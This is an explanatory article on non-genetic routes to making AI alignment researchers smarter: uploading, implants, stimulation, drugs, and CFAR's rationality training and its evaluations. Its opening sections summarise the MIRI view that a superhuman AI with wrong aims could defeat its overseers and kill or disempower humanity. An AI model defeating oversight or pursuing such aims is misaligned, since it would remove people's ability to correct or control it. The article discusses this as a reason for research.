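# Non-genetic ways of making AI alignment researchers smarter

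## Why did AI-risk pessimists want smarter researchers, and which routes avoid genetics?

Human intelligence amplification is any method that raises people's ability to solve hard problems. The idea is old, but after 2022 some of the people most worried about artificial intelligence began to argue that today's researchers cannot make very advanced AI safe, and that smarter researchers might. Much of their hope now rests on changing genes. Non-genetic routes include copying a brain into software, brain implants, stimulation through the skull, drugs, transplanted cells and training.

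AI-risk pessimists want smarter people to work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want, even when it is smarter than they are. Developers train a modern AI, a large network, on examples and feedback until it behaves well, rather than programming its goals directly. Nobody can yet inspect the result closely enough to know what it will do in situations the training never covered. People can notice and correct bad behaviour while the system is weaker than they are, but nobody knows whether that will still work once it can outthink them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

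The pessimists are writers, many of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, who expect superhuman AI built with present methods to kill or disempower humanity. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe" if developers build such AI this decade.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, argued for enhancement in a 2023 interview, the day after *Time* magazine published his call for a moratorium on AI training runs. He did not expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, and said a sane planet would shut AI development down and work on making people smarter. He doubted that genetically engineered humans would arrive in time. The long shots he listed included neurofeedback to train people out of rationalising, and scanned brains running as software. The following January, MIRI (2024) reported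 in a strategy update that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They thought it should pursue enhancement first, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Others at MIRI had more hope for ordinary alignment research.

By 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the emphasis had moved towards biology. A page on the book's website, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, invites biotech researchers and funders to get in touch. The page's reading list has seven entries on genetic engineering of future children and one on brain-computer interfaces.

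### The argument, step by step

The first premise is that alignment is probably solvable, but that the solution has to work on what *If Anyone Builds It* terms "the first critical try", because a superintelligence with the wrong aims would leave nobody to learn from the failure. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on intelligence amplification and posts as tsvibt, pointed to an asymmetry in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). People who only want to build powerful AI get many attempts, because they can study what went wrong with any version too weak to kill everyone and try again. People who need the powerful version to be safe get only one attempt, so they have to work out in theory what other engineers learn by experiment, which takes brainpower.

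The strength of this premise depends on how much researchers can learn about strong AI systems by studying weak ones. If the lessons transfer well, researchers get a series of attempts with rising stakes, and the last attempt is fairly similar to the one before it. If something important changes once a system can defeat its overseers, the pessimists are right that all the earlier attempts were practice for a different task.

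Another argument is about judgement, and its fullest version is in If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?*, which compares alignment researchers to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from merely believing that one knows, but for centuries alchemists could not tell the two apart and were reliably fooled. Scientists today still cling to pet theories until experiments force them to give them up. That is tolerable in chemistry, where a wrong theory costs an alchemist his savings. On this view, people are not yet capable enough for their belief that they have solved alignment to be good evidence that they have.

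Another option is to have AI solve the alignment problem. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel (2026), summarising their conversation in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope he described is that AIs will find the answer themselves while AI progress is at its fastest. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers is already smart enough to be dangerous. It also applies the alchemist point to this plan, arguing that people who cannot tell good alignment proposals from bad ones cannot train an AI to produce good ones or check what it produces.

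The two camps probably divide most sharply here, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution, debated Yudkowsky in August 2026 on scalable oversight, the study of how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the transcript by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky says that aligning superintelligence is beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

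Smarter humans, the argument continues, might get past the alchemist's stage. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks would have made the theory unavoidable. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They would still make mistakes, but would not be systematically overconfident. They would also start with human motives. *If Anyone Builds It* describes humans as "pre-aligned" because a modestly smarter person has the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and other people can usually follow that person's reasoning.

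This step has the weakest support. It assumes that more intelligent people better judge their own ideas in a field with little feedback, and the evidence offered is mostly the career of Einstein, who also spent his last three decades on a unified field theory that did not work out. A reader who replied to MIRI's strategy update drew a different lesson from Einstein's success. Lorentz and Poincaré, whose intelligence nobody would question, had many of the key ideas of special relativity before Einstein did, but they never took the final step because they were committed to the old notions of space and time. On that reading, alignment needs more people who start from different assumptions, and ordinary humans might then succeed within a decade. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach.

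The last step is to stop building more powerful AI. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that without an international effort to suspend frontier research "an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely". Enhancement does not replace the halt. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes giving a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades to work, and says outright that they could not win a race against the AI industry six years from now. The value of each route therefore depends on how long a pause lasts. A forty-year pause leaves time for children to grow up. With a short pause, or none, only methods that work on living adults could matter, and those are mostly non-genetic.

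### How much smarter, and measured how?

"One or two steps beyond Einstein" has no unit. The usual unit for differences in intelligence is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely a trait is spread across a population. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points. Someone at 115 scores above about 84 per cent of people, and someone at 130 above about 98 per cent.

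IQ is meant to measure general intelligence, or g. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as rotating shapes or remembering digits. Statisticians define g as the common factor they extract from those correlations. It summarizes how scores vary together and does not correspond to any one part of the brain. The difference between g and a test score matters for every enhancement method, because practice or a drug can raise the score on one test without changing g.

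*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) cites links between IQ and both income and success in many well-paid jobs. Research ability is harder to predict from IQ. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) treats IQ as a "very imperfect" but sufficient proxy for problem-solving, and its list of what alignment work requires includes creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement. An IQ test measures none of those directly. It also doesn't measure the ability to know when one's own reasoning has gone wrong, which the alchemist argument calls for, so a method could raise a researcher's IQ by 15 points without making them any less attached to a bad theory.

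Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people 7 SDs above the mean in intelligence, a level he puts at one person in a trillion. He calls this strong amplification. No test can measure that level, because test makers calibrate scores on real people and nobody like this exists, so the figure is best read as "far beyond anyone alive". Weak amplification means smaller gains, such as those from getting rid of lead poisoning, which he supports but does not expect to raise humanity's maximum intelligence by much. Weak methods may be no easier to find than strong ones. *FAQ*, a LessWrong post about weak amplification, points out that the hard part is having any good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence at all.

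### The genetic yardstick and the alternatives

The pessimists compare every other route with germline engineering, which means choosing or changing the genome of a future child. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny association with IQ, and researchers add them up into a polygenic score. Benson-Tilsen starts from a score that explains about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which means it correlates with IQ at √0.12, or roughly 0.35. Moving a genome up by one SD on the score should therefore raise expected IQ by about a third of an SD, and ten SDs on the score would give about 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. This estimate assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond any genome yet observed. Researchers also cannot yet reliably give an engineered cell the chemical marks on its DNA that it needs to develop into a healthy baby, and the child would then need years to grow up. Editing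 genes in adult brains would avoid that wait, but nobody has solved how to deliver the editing machinery to enough brain cells, the editors can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes had their effect in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adults is 2 or 3 SDs.

The routes that do not change genes are these:

- Uploading would scan a person's brain and run it as a program, a whole brain emulation, which engineers could then speed up, copy or improve.
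- A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both, and could in principle link distant regions of one brain, or two people's brains.
- Surgeons could add brain tissue, by transplanting neurons grown in the laboratory or by wiring a brain to neurons in a dish.
- Non-invasive stimulation applies electric current, magnetic pulses or ultrasound through the skull.
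- Drugs might sharpen attention and wakefulness, or, more speculatively, return an adult brain to a childlike capacity for learning.
- Training, including the rationality training that some of the pessimists helped to develop, tries to teach better habits of thought to the brain a person already has.

### Algernon's law

One general objection applies to most of that list. Yudkowsky (1996) stated it in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last. If a simple change to the brain made people much smarter without any drawback, natural selection should have found it long ago, so any such change either has a hidden drawback or is one that evolution could not reach.

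A year later Yudkowsky (1997), in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, sorted the possible drawbacks of greater intelligence into three kinds. The smarter person might have fewer children, because of persecution or lack of interest. The change might run into a physical limit, such as the width of the birth canal or the energy that neurons burn. Or one mental ability might grow by taking resources from another, which he considered the main case. He illustrated this with a search tree, a branching set of possibilities that a mind explores. A tree with two branches at each step and a depth of ten steps needs about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, neurons. Doubling the neurons adds one step, a gain of 10 per cent. A brain that gave all of one ability's neurons to another would lose the first ability and barely improve the second. Real brains may not work like search trees, so the numbers are weak evidence,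 but the model shows how diverting many resources could produce only a small improvement.

Bostrom and colleagues turned the rule into a question to ask of any proposed enhancement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They accept three kinds of answer. First, conditions may have changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a heavy burden for hunter-gatherers but is trivial for people with supermarkets. Caesarean sections have also loosened the old limit on the size of a baby's head. Second, the enhancement may require things evolution could not produce, such as metal wire or computers. Third, evolution selects for reproduction, so people may gladly accept a change that leaves them with fewer descendants but gives them something they value more.

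The law is a weaker argument against small gains than against large ones. Suppose evolution has set some trade-off at the point that maximises reproductive fitness. The fitness curve is flat at that point, so a small shift of size *d* towards intelligence can bring a gain proportional to *d* while fitness falls only in proportion to *d*². It would therefore be surprising if a drug turned good researchers into Einsteins, but not very surprising if it had a modest benefit.

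The question is easier to answer for some of the routes listed above than for others. Uploading and implants use materials that no organism could have evolved. Adding neurons surgically in adulthood avoids the limit that the birth canal sets on brain size. For germline engineering, Benson-Tilsen notes that people could select for intelligence far more strongly than nature did. None of this shows that a method works. For example, the fact that evolution had no electrodes doesn't mean that electrodes make anyone smarter.

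Drugs and brain stimulation look less promising, since they mostly turn up or down something the brain already regulates. Bostrom and colleagues give caffeine and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, as examples that call for caution. Sleep has functions beyond saving energy that nobody fully understands, so cutting it could harm even well-fed people. Yudkowsky compared running current through the frontal cortex to trying to speed up a computer by doubling its wattage.

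Algernon's Law doesn't apply to training, which changes what a brain has learned but not its tissue. Yudkowsky still didn't find training promising in 1996. He wrote in *Algernon's Law* that humanity had been trying out better ways of thinking for 2,500 years, and that although science and Socrates counted for quite a bit, "it's not enough". His institute later spent much of 2006 to 2012 building a community around better ways of thinking.

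## Which routes did the surveys list, and how did they rank them?

At least six surveys of the ways to make a person smarter have appeared since 2006. Three came from Oxford and three from the rationalists, the loose community around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. The surveys rank different methods first, mostly because their writers wanted gains of very different sizes. Memory tricks, for example, come first in one survey and are dismissed in one word in another.

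### Small gains

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the first two Oxford surveys at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their 2006 review, *Converging Cognitive Enhancements*, covered methods that were already available or likely to arrive soon. *Cognitive Enhancement*, published in 2009, covered methods, ethics and regulation. Sandberg and Bostrom counted anything that improves how a person handles information as cognitive enhancement, whether it works inside or outside the skull, so education, diet and software appear alongside drugs, magnetic stimulation, genetic modification and implants.

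As a rule of thumb, the surveys estimated that the biomedical methods of the time improved performance on a typical test by 10 to 20 per cent. Training could produce much larger gains, sometimes over 1,000 per cent on a memory task, but only on the trained task. A drug that improves working memory, by contrast, should help a little with every task that uses it.

Bostrom and Sandberg's argument was about populations. They were not trying to bring anyone near Einstein's level, and neither result would. Economists had modelled the cost of lead in drinking water and found that losing even a few IQ points per person is expensive across a whole society, so gaining a few should be worth a lot. Much of the 2009 paper deals with fairness, authenticity and drug regulation, since regulators approve medicines for treating disease and have no category for improving healthy people. Those questions matter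 most for a product with modest effects that millions of people might use.

The first rationalist survey also covered mainly modest methods, though it came from people with larger ambitions. *Intelligence Amplification Map* (Anders, 2021) describes a literature review that Joe Corabi led between May and August 2011. Justin Shovelain was the other researcher, and Geoff Anders gave some help and wrote the report. The report probably came from Leverage Research, a private institute with close ties to the rationalists. David Z. Morris names Anders as its founder in *Crying Through the Walls*, a critical newsletter article about the institute. Leverage Research (2023) says it was founded in 2011 and spends some of its time publishing reports on its earlier work.

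The group was interested in a feedback loop in which people who study intelligence amplification make themselves smarter, do better research and become smarter again. They also worried about whether the people who came out of the loop would act for humanity's benefit. Corabi rated 46 methods from 1 to 5 on the size of the effect, how much that type of effect matters, the chance that the method works, and the cost, and put a question mark where he could not judge.

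Corabi's accompanying paper sorts methods by what a person does, with categories for cognitive training, heuristics, creativity training, meditation, biofeedback, drugs, nutrition, exercise and physical stimulation of the brain. It has no category for genes, implants or uploads. A researcher could have started most of these methods that summer, which suits a plan that begins with researchers improving themselves.

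Four memory techniques received the highest ratings. The most famous is the method of loci. The user memorises a series of places, such as the houses along a familiar road, then turns each item to remember into a vivid picture and imagines one picture in each place. The 2006 world memory champion used it to learn 1,040 random digits in half an hour. Nobody doubts that it works, which helps explain the high rating. But Corabi wrote that these techniques help people use their existing abilities better without improving the abilities themselves. Facts stored this way also do not "sink in", so it is hard to draw inferences from them without a lot of rehearsal. This is a serious limitation for alignment research, where the difficulty is rarely a shortage of memorised facts. Anders had little confidence in the ratings because Corabi had tested few of the methods himself. The group's next step was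 to look more closely at cognitive training.

### Much larger gains

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead asked how an intellect could arise that greatly exceeds people in practically every field. His chapter on possible paths covers artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations.

Most of the methods from the 2009 paper would contribute little toward that target. Bostrom thought it implausible that any chemical could make a healthy person dramatically more intelligent, and the biological method he took most seriously was embryo selection. He considered implants an unlikely source of superintelligence and expected better organisations mainly to speed up work on the other paths. His best guess was that artificial intelligence would reach superintelligence first. Bostrom had therefore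 ranked genetics above drugs and implants in print ten years before Benson-Tilsen's overview. But he was asking where superintelligence might come from, while the pessimists want smarter people to exist before superintelligence does.

Benson-Tilsen's overview came out in October 2024. He chose the target of 7 SDs because he thinks that building advanced AI safely will require solving philosophical problems that nobody now alive could solve in the few decades available. He aims no higher because each further change to the process that creates humans adds risk. He opens with a summary table and says five times in one sentence of its caption that the numbers are made up. The ranking therefore depends on the arguments in the text, where he writes that germline engineering "is the way that will work."

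Below it he discusses emulation, gene editing in adults, signalling molecules that might return an adult brain to a more childlike state, electrical links between brains or between parts of one brain, transplanted neurons, and tools and habits that support thinking. He thinks a link between two people's brains is worth trying because it might need far fewer connections than rewiring a single brain. He is more critical of emulation because researchers would have to build a working mind before they could improve it, whereas the other methods start with a working human brain.

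He then lists methods he considers too weak. He calls drugs, brain training, sleep, gut bacteria, memory systems and note-taking software "weaksauce". He says the same of ordinary brain-computer interfaces, because nobody knows how to write code that would be useful to a mind. He thinks neurofeedback, which shows people their own brain activity so they can learn to change it, is a better bet than most of the list, though probably still too weak.

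His reason in the case of magnetic stimulation is that it might bring someone who is performing badly back to normal by removing inhibitions or the after-effects of trauma. It probably would not raise the limit of what that person can understand, since most people already have some days when they think as well as they ever will. This is a good argument against expecting magnetic stimulation to produce a 7-SD researcher, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because a scientist who had twice as many of those days might well get further with a hard problem.

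Commenters on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's LessWrong overview disputed its ranking. One, who had studied enhancement for several years before moving to alignment, agreed that germline engineering could achieve a lot over several generations but thought there wasn't enough time for even one. The same commenter rated brain-computer interfaces higher than Benson-Tilsen did, and rated transplanted tissue lower, arguing that wrongly connected neurons cause more trouble than missing ones. Another thought emulation was closer than the overview's table suggested, citing a 48 per cent chance by 2039 on the prediction market Manifold. Someone replied that Manifold's long-range prices mean little because traders have strong incentives to bet on questions that resolve soon.

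The commenter also saw no reason to think that ultrasound is inherently weaker than signalling molecules, given how little anyone has explored it, and this objection is harder to answer. Benson-Tilsen put ultrasound on the weak list and signalling molecules among the main routes, although he wrote that he had not looked into the molecules enough to know whether the idea made sense. Neither method has results to support it, so at least here he seems to have ranked them by how large an effect he could imagine.

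In August 2025 another LessWrong writer surveyed biological methods for adults, partly because there may not be time to wait for children to grow up. The survey leaves out implants, uploads, software and institutions, and discusses gene editing only briefly because others have covered it well. The goal is adults as capable as existing geniuses, which is far below 7 SDs. The survey sorts methods by biological level, from gene networks to cells, brain structure and the brain's energy supply. The writer favours a few "hub" molecules that each control hundreds of genes, and expects modern AI to speed up the search for them. The writer concedes that there are no robust estimates of how many IQ points any method other than gene editing would add, so the survey identifies parts of the brain that look promising but can't rank them by size of effect.

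### Copying nature

Benson-Tilsen's ranking is based on a distinction between two ways of finding out what makes a brain smart. One is to look at what has already produced capable brains in nature and supply more of it. The other is to reason about how thinking works and test ideas.

| Route | Benson-Tilsen's label | What nature has already shown |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering and adult gene editing | Copying nature | Living people with certain variants score higher on IQ tests |
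| Signalling molecules | Copying nature | Children's brains learn in ways that adult brains do not |
| Electrical links within or between brains | Copying nature | Neurons organise themselves usefully when connected, and human brains contain a lot of long-range wiring |
| Brain emulation | Working it out | An ordinary brain works, but nature does not show how to improve a simulated one |
| Tools, methods of thought and institutions | Working it out | Very little, because nobody can observe thinking directly |

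The distinction matters in the first row. A research group might have a thousand possible changes to the brain and no good theory of intelligence. If the changes are genetic variants, people already carry different combinations of them, so the group can check which combinations go with higher scores without understanding why. If the changes are drugs, the group has to guess which ones might work and then test them one at a time.

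Genetic data can also rule out attractive theories. The 2025 survey points out that the variants associated with intelligence cluster in genes involved in the growth and connection of neurons, not in genes that affect mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. This is evidence against the theory that people differ in g mainly because their mitochondria differ in efficiency. It also gives drug companies reason to reconsider before testing drugs that target mitochondria.

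Researchers have extracted only part of this information so far. Benson-Tilsen estimates that genes account for more than 70 per cent of the differences in IQ between people. His polygenic score accounts for 12 per cent of the differences, roughly a sixth of that genetic share.

The other rows labelled "copying nature" have much weaker support. White matter, the brain's long-range wiring, takes up about a tenth of the volume of a rodent's brain and about half of a human's. Benson-Tilsen infers that fast communication between distant areas matters for intelligence, which is reasonable. But a comparison between species doesn't show that adding wiring to a human brain would improve a person's thinking, and researchers have no natural cases of people with the extra connections a million electrodes would provide. Evidence for the signalling molecules is limited in a similar way, because children's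 capacity for learning doesn't show what would happen if it were restored in a middle-aged adult, and nobody has had that done.

Even the genetic evidence applies less widely than the table suggests. The people studied had carried their variants since conception, so the correlations are direct evidence about changing embryos but not about editing adults.

Correlations can also mislead about causes. People with larger brains tend to have somewhat higher IQs, with a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.33. The correlation becomes much smaller or disappears when researchers compare siblings, which suggests that a good part of it comes from other differences between families. The 2025 survey also reports that differences in the shape of neurons' branches explained about a quarter of the variation in IQ in the people studied, but this doesn't show whether growing more branches in an adult would help.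 Geneticists can check for causes better than is possible for most other facts about the brain, because siblings inherit their parents' variants nearly at random. If the sibling with the higher polygenic score also tends to have the higher IQ, the family they share cannot be the explanation.

The principle is sound where it rests on measured differences between people, but it becomes a bias when a lack of data counts against a method. Gene studies are large because DNA is cheap to read and many people have taken some kind of mental test. No similarly large group has dense brain implants, so implants would look worse by this standard regardless of what they may eventually be able to do.

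The principle also favours traits that tests already measure, because researchers can only copy a trait that has been scored in a great many people. No large genetic study covers the self-criticism needed according to the alchemist argument. If that ability is separate from IQ, there is little more evidence for germline engineering than for training.

One clear advantage of methods for adults is that researchers can test them quickly. They can give a drug to a random half of a group of volunteers, test everyone a few weeks later, and get direct evidence of whether the drug works. With germline engineering, they would have to wait for children to grow up before learning whether a design had worked, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that this makes the method harder to improve by trial and error. Researchers could therefore collect the missing evidence for many non-genetic methods fairly quickly. A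 low ranking is fair for methods where good trials have already found little effect.

Emulation fits the scheme awkwardly. It would copy more of nature than any other method, since it would reproduce a whole brain, but Benson-Tilsen puts it under "working it out" because someone would still have to discover how to make the simulated brain think better. Running it faster, or running many copies, would not require that discovery.

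### Money for enhancement in 2026

The choice between these methods became practical in 2026, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The fund helps Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn decide where to donate. It planned to distribute $2–4 million in this round, about a tenth of the $20–40 million it expected to distribute in total that year. Climate change and animal welfare had rounds of the same size.

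The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it. Charities and companies could apply until 8 July, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November. It presents enhancement, particularly of intelligence, as a way for humans to "keep pace with AI", whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people would lose such a race.

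Benson-Tilsen was one of several recommenders and did not have the final say over grants. Before the deadline, he described what he personally hoped to support. An ideal applicant would explain the principle behind a technology capable of strong amplification, set out a path to the finished product, identify the main obstacles and propose a project to remove one of them. He admitted this standard was unrealistic and would accept a project that did part of it. He was much less interested in projects that could plausibly achieve only a small gain at best, though he thought a fair chance of a small but real increase could be worth funding.

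His preferences followed his ranking: germline engineering had a full section and a separate list of projects, while the other methods had a few paragraphs each. Anyone proposing work on emulation would first have to persuade him that it was less dangerous than he thought. He wanted someone to work out how implants could raise intelligence at all, and was curious about ways to connect to the brain that kill fewer neurons. He thought existing research on reprogramming brain cells was too cautious. One bolder idea was to loosen the protein nets that surround many adult neurons and help hold their connections in place, if someone could do it safely. He was also open to fundraising, advocacy and work on how to govern the technology.

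He counted a method as producing a real gain only if it made a person better at solving hard problems. Staying awake longer, feeling happier, recovering from brain fog or scoring higher on a test that doesn't carry over to difficult thinking would not qualify. Most of the methods in the 2011 map, including the four memory techniques at the top, would have trouble meeting that standard. He would need a lot of convincing about magnetic stimulation, and said the burden of proof for software tools would be large.

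He wanted to see several projects, including better tests that could detect a real increase in intelligence. These tests would probably help the non-genetic methods more than the method he favoured. If practice could not inflate the scores, a group working on a drug or a stimulator could find out within months whether it had made anyone smarter.

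## Did rationality training make alignment researchers more capable?

Some of the pessimists tried teaching people to think better before they put their hopes in biology, much of it through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs short courses on thinking and making decisions. Most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop by the start of 2017, so alignment researchers have taken this training themselves.

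### A school for clearer thinking

Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. According to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to look for a solution. The first "minicamp" ran that May. Salamon founded CFAR a year later, and the Wikipedia article *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch as her co-founders. Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012) advertised the next three camps with a quote from an earlier participant: "if you're looking for superpowers, this is the place to start."

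The standard workshop settled at about four and a half days, usually with around 32 people. Its techniques came from several sources. Trigger-action plans, which tie an intended action to a specific cue, came from academic psychology. Focusing, a way of putting vague feelings into words, came from the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin. CFAR's staff devised double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a smaller claim that would change both their minds if it turned out differently, and then investigate it.

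In goal factoring, for example, a person writes down something they do or are considering, then lists all its benefits and drawbacks for them. For each item, they ask whether something else could provide the benefit or remove the drawback. Then they make a new plan and imagine carrying it out. If they still feel reluctant, the list is probably missing something.

CFAR's (2017) case studies of its alumni describe how Benya Fallenstein used rationality training to decide on a job. She had worked with MIRI while at the University of Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time, but leaving her PhD felt impossible for reasons she could not put into words. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, she talked it through with a CFAR staff member and worked out why leaving felt so bad. The problems turned out to be fixable, and she became MIRI's first major research hire after it turned to technical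 work.

### The turn to AI risk

CFAR began running courses for future alignment researchers before it announced any change of mission. In 2015 it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week course that MIRI paid for. A workshop for machine learning researchers followed in September 2016.

In December 2016 Salamon made CFAR's focus on AI explicit in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. She argued that poor collective reasoning held back work on AI safety more than a shortage of supporters did, so CFAR would try to improve how people think, alone and together, in the fairly small groups working on threats to humanity's survival. This was in effect a plan for human intelligence amplification. The intended audience she listed included people who wanted to understand how thinking works "even in domains as confusing as AI safety".

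She called the aim "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", meaning that CFAR wanted people to hold more accurate beliefs and would not simply spread its own. A Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so "boosting" is backwards, as one reader pointed out.

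Some supporters doubted that it could keep the two apart. One donor planned to stop giving because they thought staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that supported the worry. Another reader thought the training neglected imagination, and believed that having ideas is a skill people can practise. Checking ideas carefully is of little use to someone who has too few of them, so this objection matters if alignment is short of original approaches.

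CFAR's ties to MIRI grew closer. In November 2017 the two organisations held a five-day workshop that a CFAR newsletter called an "attempted mind-meld" (CFAR, 2017). From February 2018 they ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops that mixed rationality classes with sessions on AI risk. They held eight in the first year and many more in 2019. Most participants had a technical interview beforehand, and the staff were partly assessing them as possible MIRI employees.

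### The randomised trial

CFAR tried to measure its results early, which few self-improvement programs do. In 2012 it randomly admitted 15 of 32 applicants to its minicamps and used the other 17 as a control group. Both groups answered questions again a year later. Income, happiness and exercise showed no visible improvement. Emotional stability and general self-efficacy (the belief that one can deal with problems), both measured by brief questionnaires, did improve significantly.

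The trial was too small to settle much. A simple comparison of 15 people with 17 would miss a true effect of 0.7 SD (equivalent to around ten points on the IQ scale) about half the time. The staff had also asked many questions, so a few positive results could easily have been luck. They said they knew about these limitations in advance and wanted to find out which ideas deserved a proper test.

The most relevant measure came from interviews held before the 2012 workshops. Participants discussed intellectual topics, and staff scored how well they reasoned. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR didn't repeat the interviews after the workshops or use them in later studies. CFAR also left the trial unpublished for years, which Dan Keys, who ran its surveys, later called a mistake. A member of an earlier comparison group said the lack of published results made him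 trust the next study less.

### The 2015 before-and-after study

The next study was larger but had no control group. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys surveyed people who attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, once about a week before the workshop and again roughly a year later. Of the 196 who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. Their average age was just under 27. The table shows some of the results, with changes measured in SDs of participants' pre-workshop scores.

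| Outcome | Change | How participants answered |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | +0.45 | Rated themselves |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 | Rated themselves |
| Satisfaction with work or study | +0.36 | Rated themselves |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 | Personality questionnaire |
| Solving a logic puzzle | +0.19, not significant | Right or wrong answer |
| Openness to ideas | +0.06, not significant | Personality questionnaire |
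| Income | +0.05, not significant | Reported an amount |
| Hours worked | −0.10, not significant | Reported a number |

Most of the clear gains are on questions where people described themselves. Among the countable outcomes, the share of participants in a romantic relationship rose from 58 to 67 per cent.

The puzzle is one example of how reasoning could be tested. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34 per cent of participants got it right, and afterwards 43 per cent did, a difference that could easily be chance. Keys also tested for three well-known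 biases, including anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. He could not detect any of the three in his sample even before the training, so these tests could not have shown an improvement.

Keys noted that people who got nothing from a workshop may be less likely to answer a survey about it. If the 61 who dropped out had not changed at all, the largest effect would fall from 0.45 to about 0.31. He thought that too pessimistic, partly because following up with late responders in two of the groups left the average about the same. He also considered whether participants had changed simply because they were getting older, but conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 SD a year in people's twenties, and participants who waited 15 months before the second survey had not improved more than those who waited six.

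Those checks make ageing an unlikely explanation, but they deal less well with participants' expectations. Participants had just spent four days learning that it is good to plan for obstacles, and a year later they rated themselves as better at it. Keys advised giving less weight to that result. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, an attendee at a later workshop compared the gain in work satisfaction with the effect of antidepressants, typically about 0.3 SD over placebo, and found it impressive. But the antidepressant figure excludes the improvement seen in people who took a placebo, while CFAR's figure includes the effects of everything that happened to its participants in a year.

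Neither study shows whether the training produced better research, because neither examined any research. Keys wrote that participants' "epistemics", meaning how well they form beliefs, were not a focus of his study. CFAR did not measure general intelligence. When a reader later asked about Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test that correlates fairly closely with general intelligence, someone replied that a person could become a far better practical problem-solver with little change in their score. That may well be true, but detecting such an improvement would require another test, and CFAR didn't have one.

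### Recruiting researchers or improving them?

A workshop can add to alignment research by making researchers better or by recruiting people who would otherwise have done something else. The evidence for recruitment is much stronger.

In its 2017 impact report, CFAR found that 159 of 894 alumni had moved to a substantially more valuable path partly because of its programmes. Of the 159, 15 had worked at or with MIRI and 28 were taking steps towards a technical career in AI safety, but 32 were included for donating money, and an extra $5,000 was enough to qualify. Staff then wrote detailed profiles of 22 of the alumni with the greatest impact. Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety. All twelve had known about the subject before they attended, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. Most of the 22 had struck staff as unusually promising when they arrived.

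The staff also conceded in the report that they could estimate their influence on a career change fairly well but struggled to estimate how much they had increased people's skill. The 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers was meant to make them more careful when reasoning about AI, but the staff found it hard to tell whether it had.

Researchers did report getting better. Jessica Taylor, who led one of MIRI's two research agendas, estimated that she had become 15 to 20 per cent more productive, and she used Focusing when she got stuck on a problem. Scott Garrabrant, MIRI's main author on logical induction (a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them), said a CFAR technique had given him a new way to frame a research question. Soares estimated that gains in his staff's personal effectiveness accounted for 5 to 10 per cent of MIRI's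 research output.

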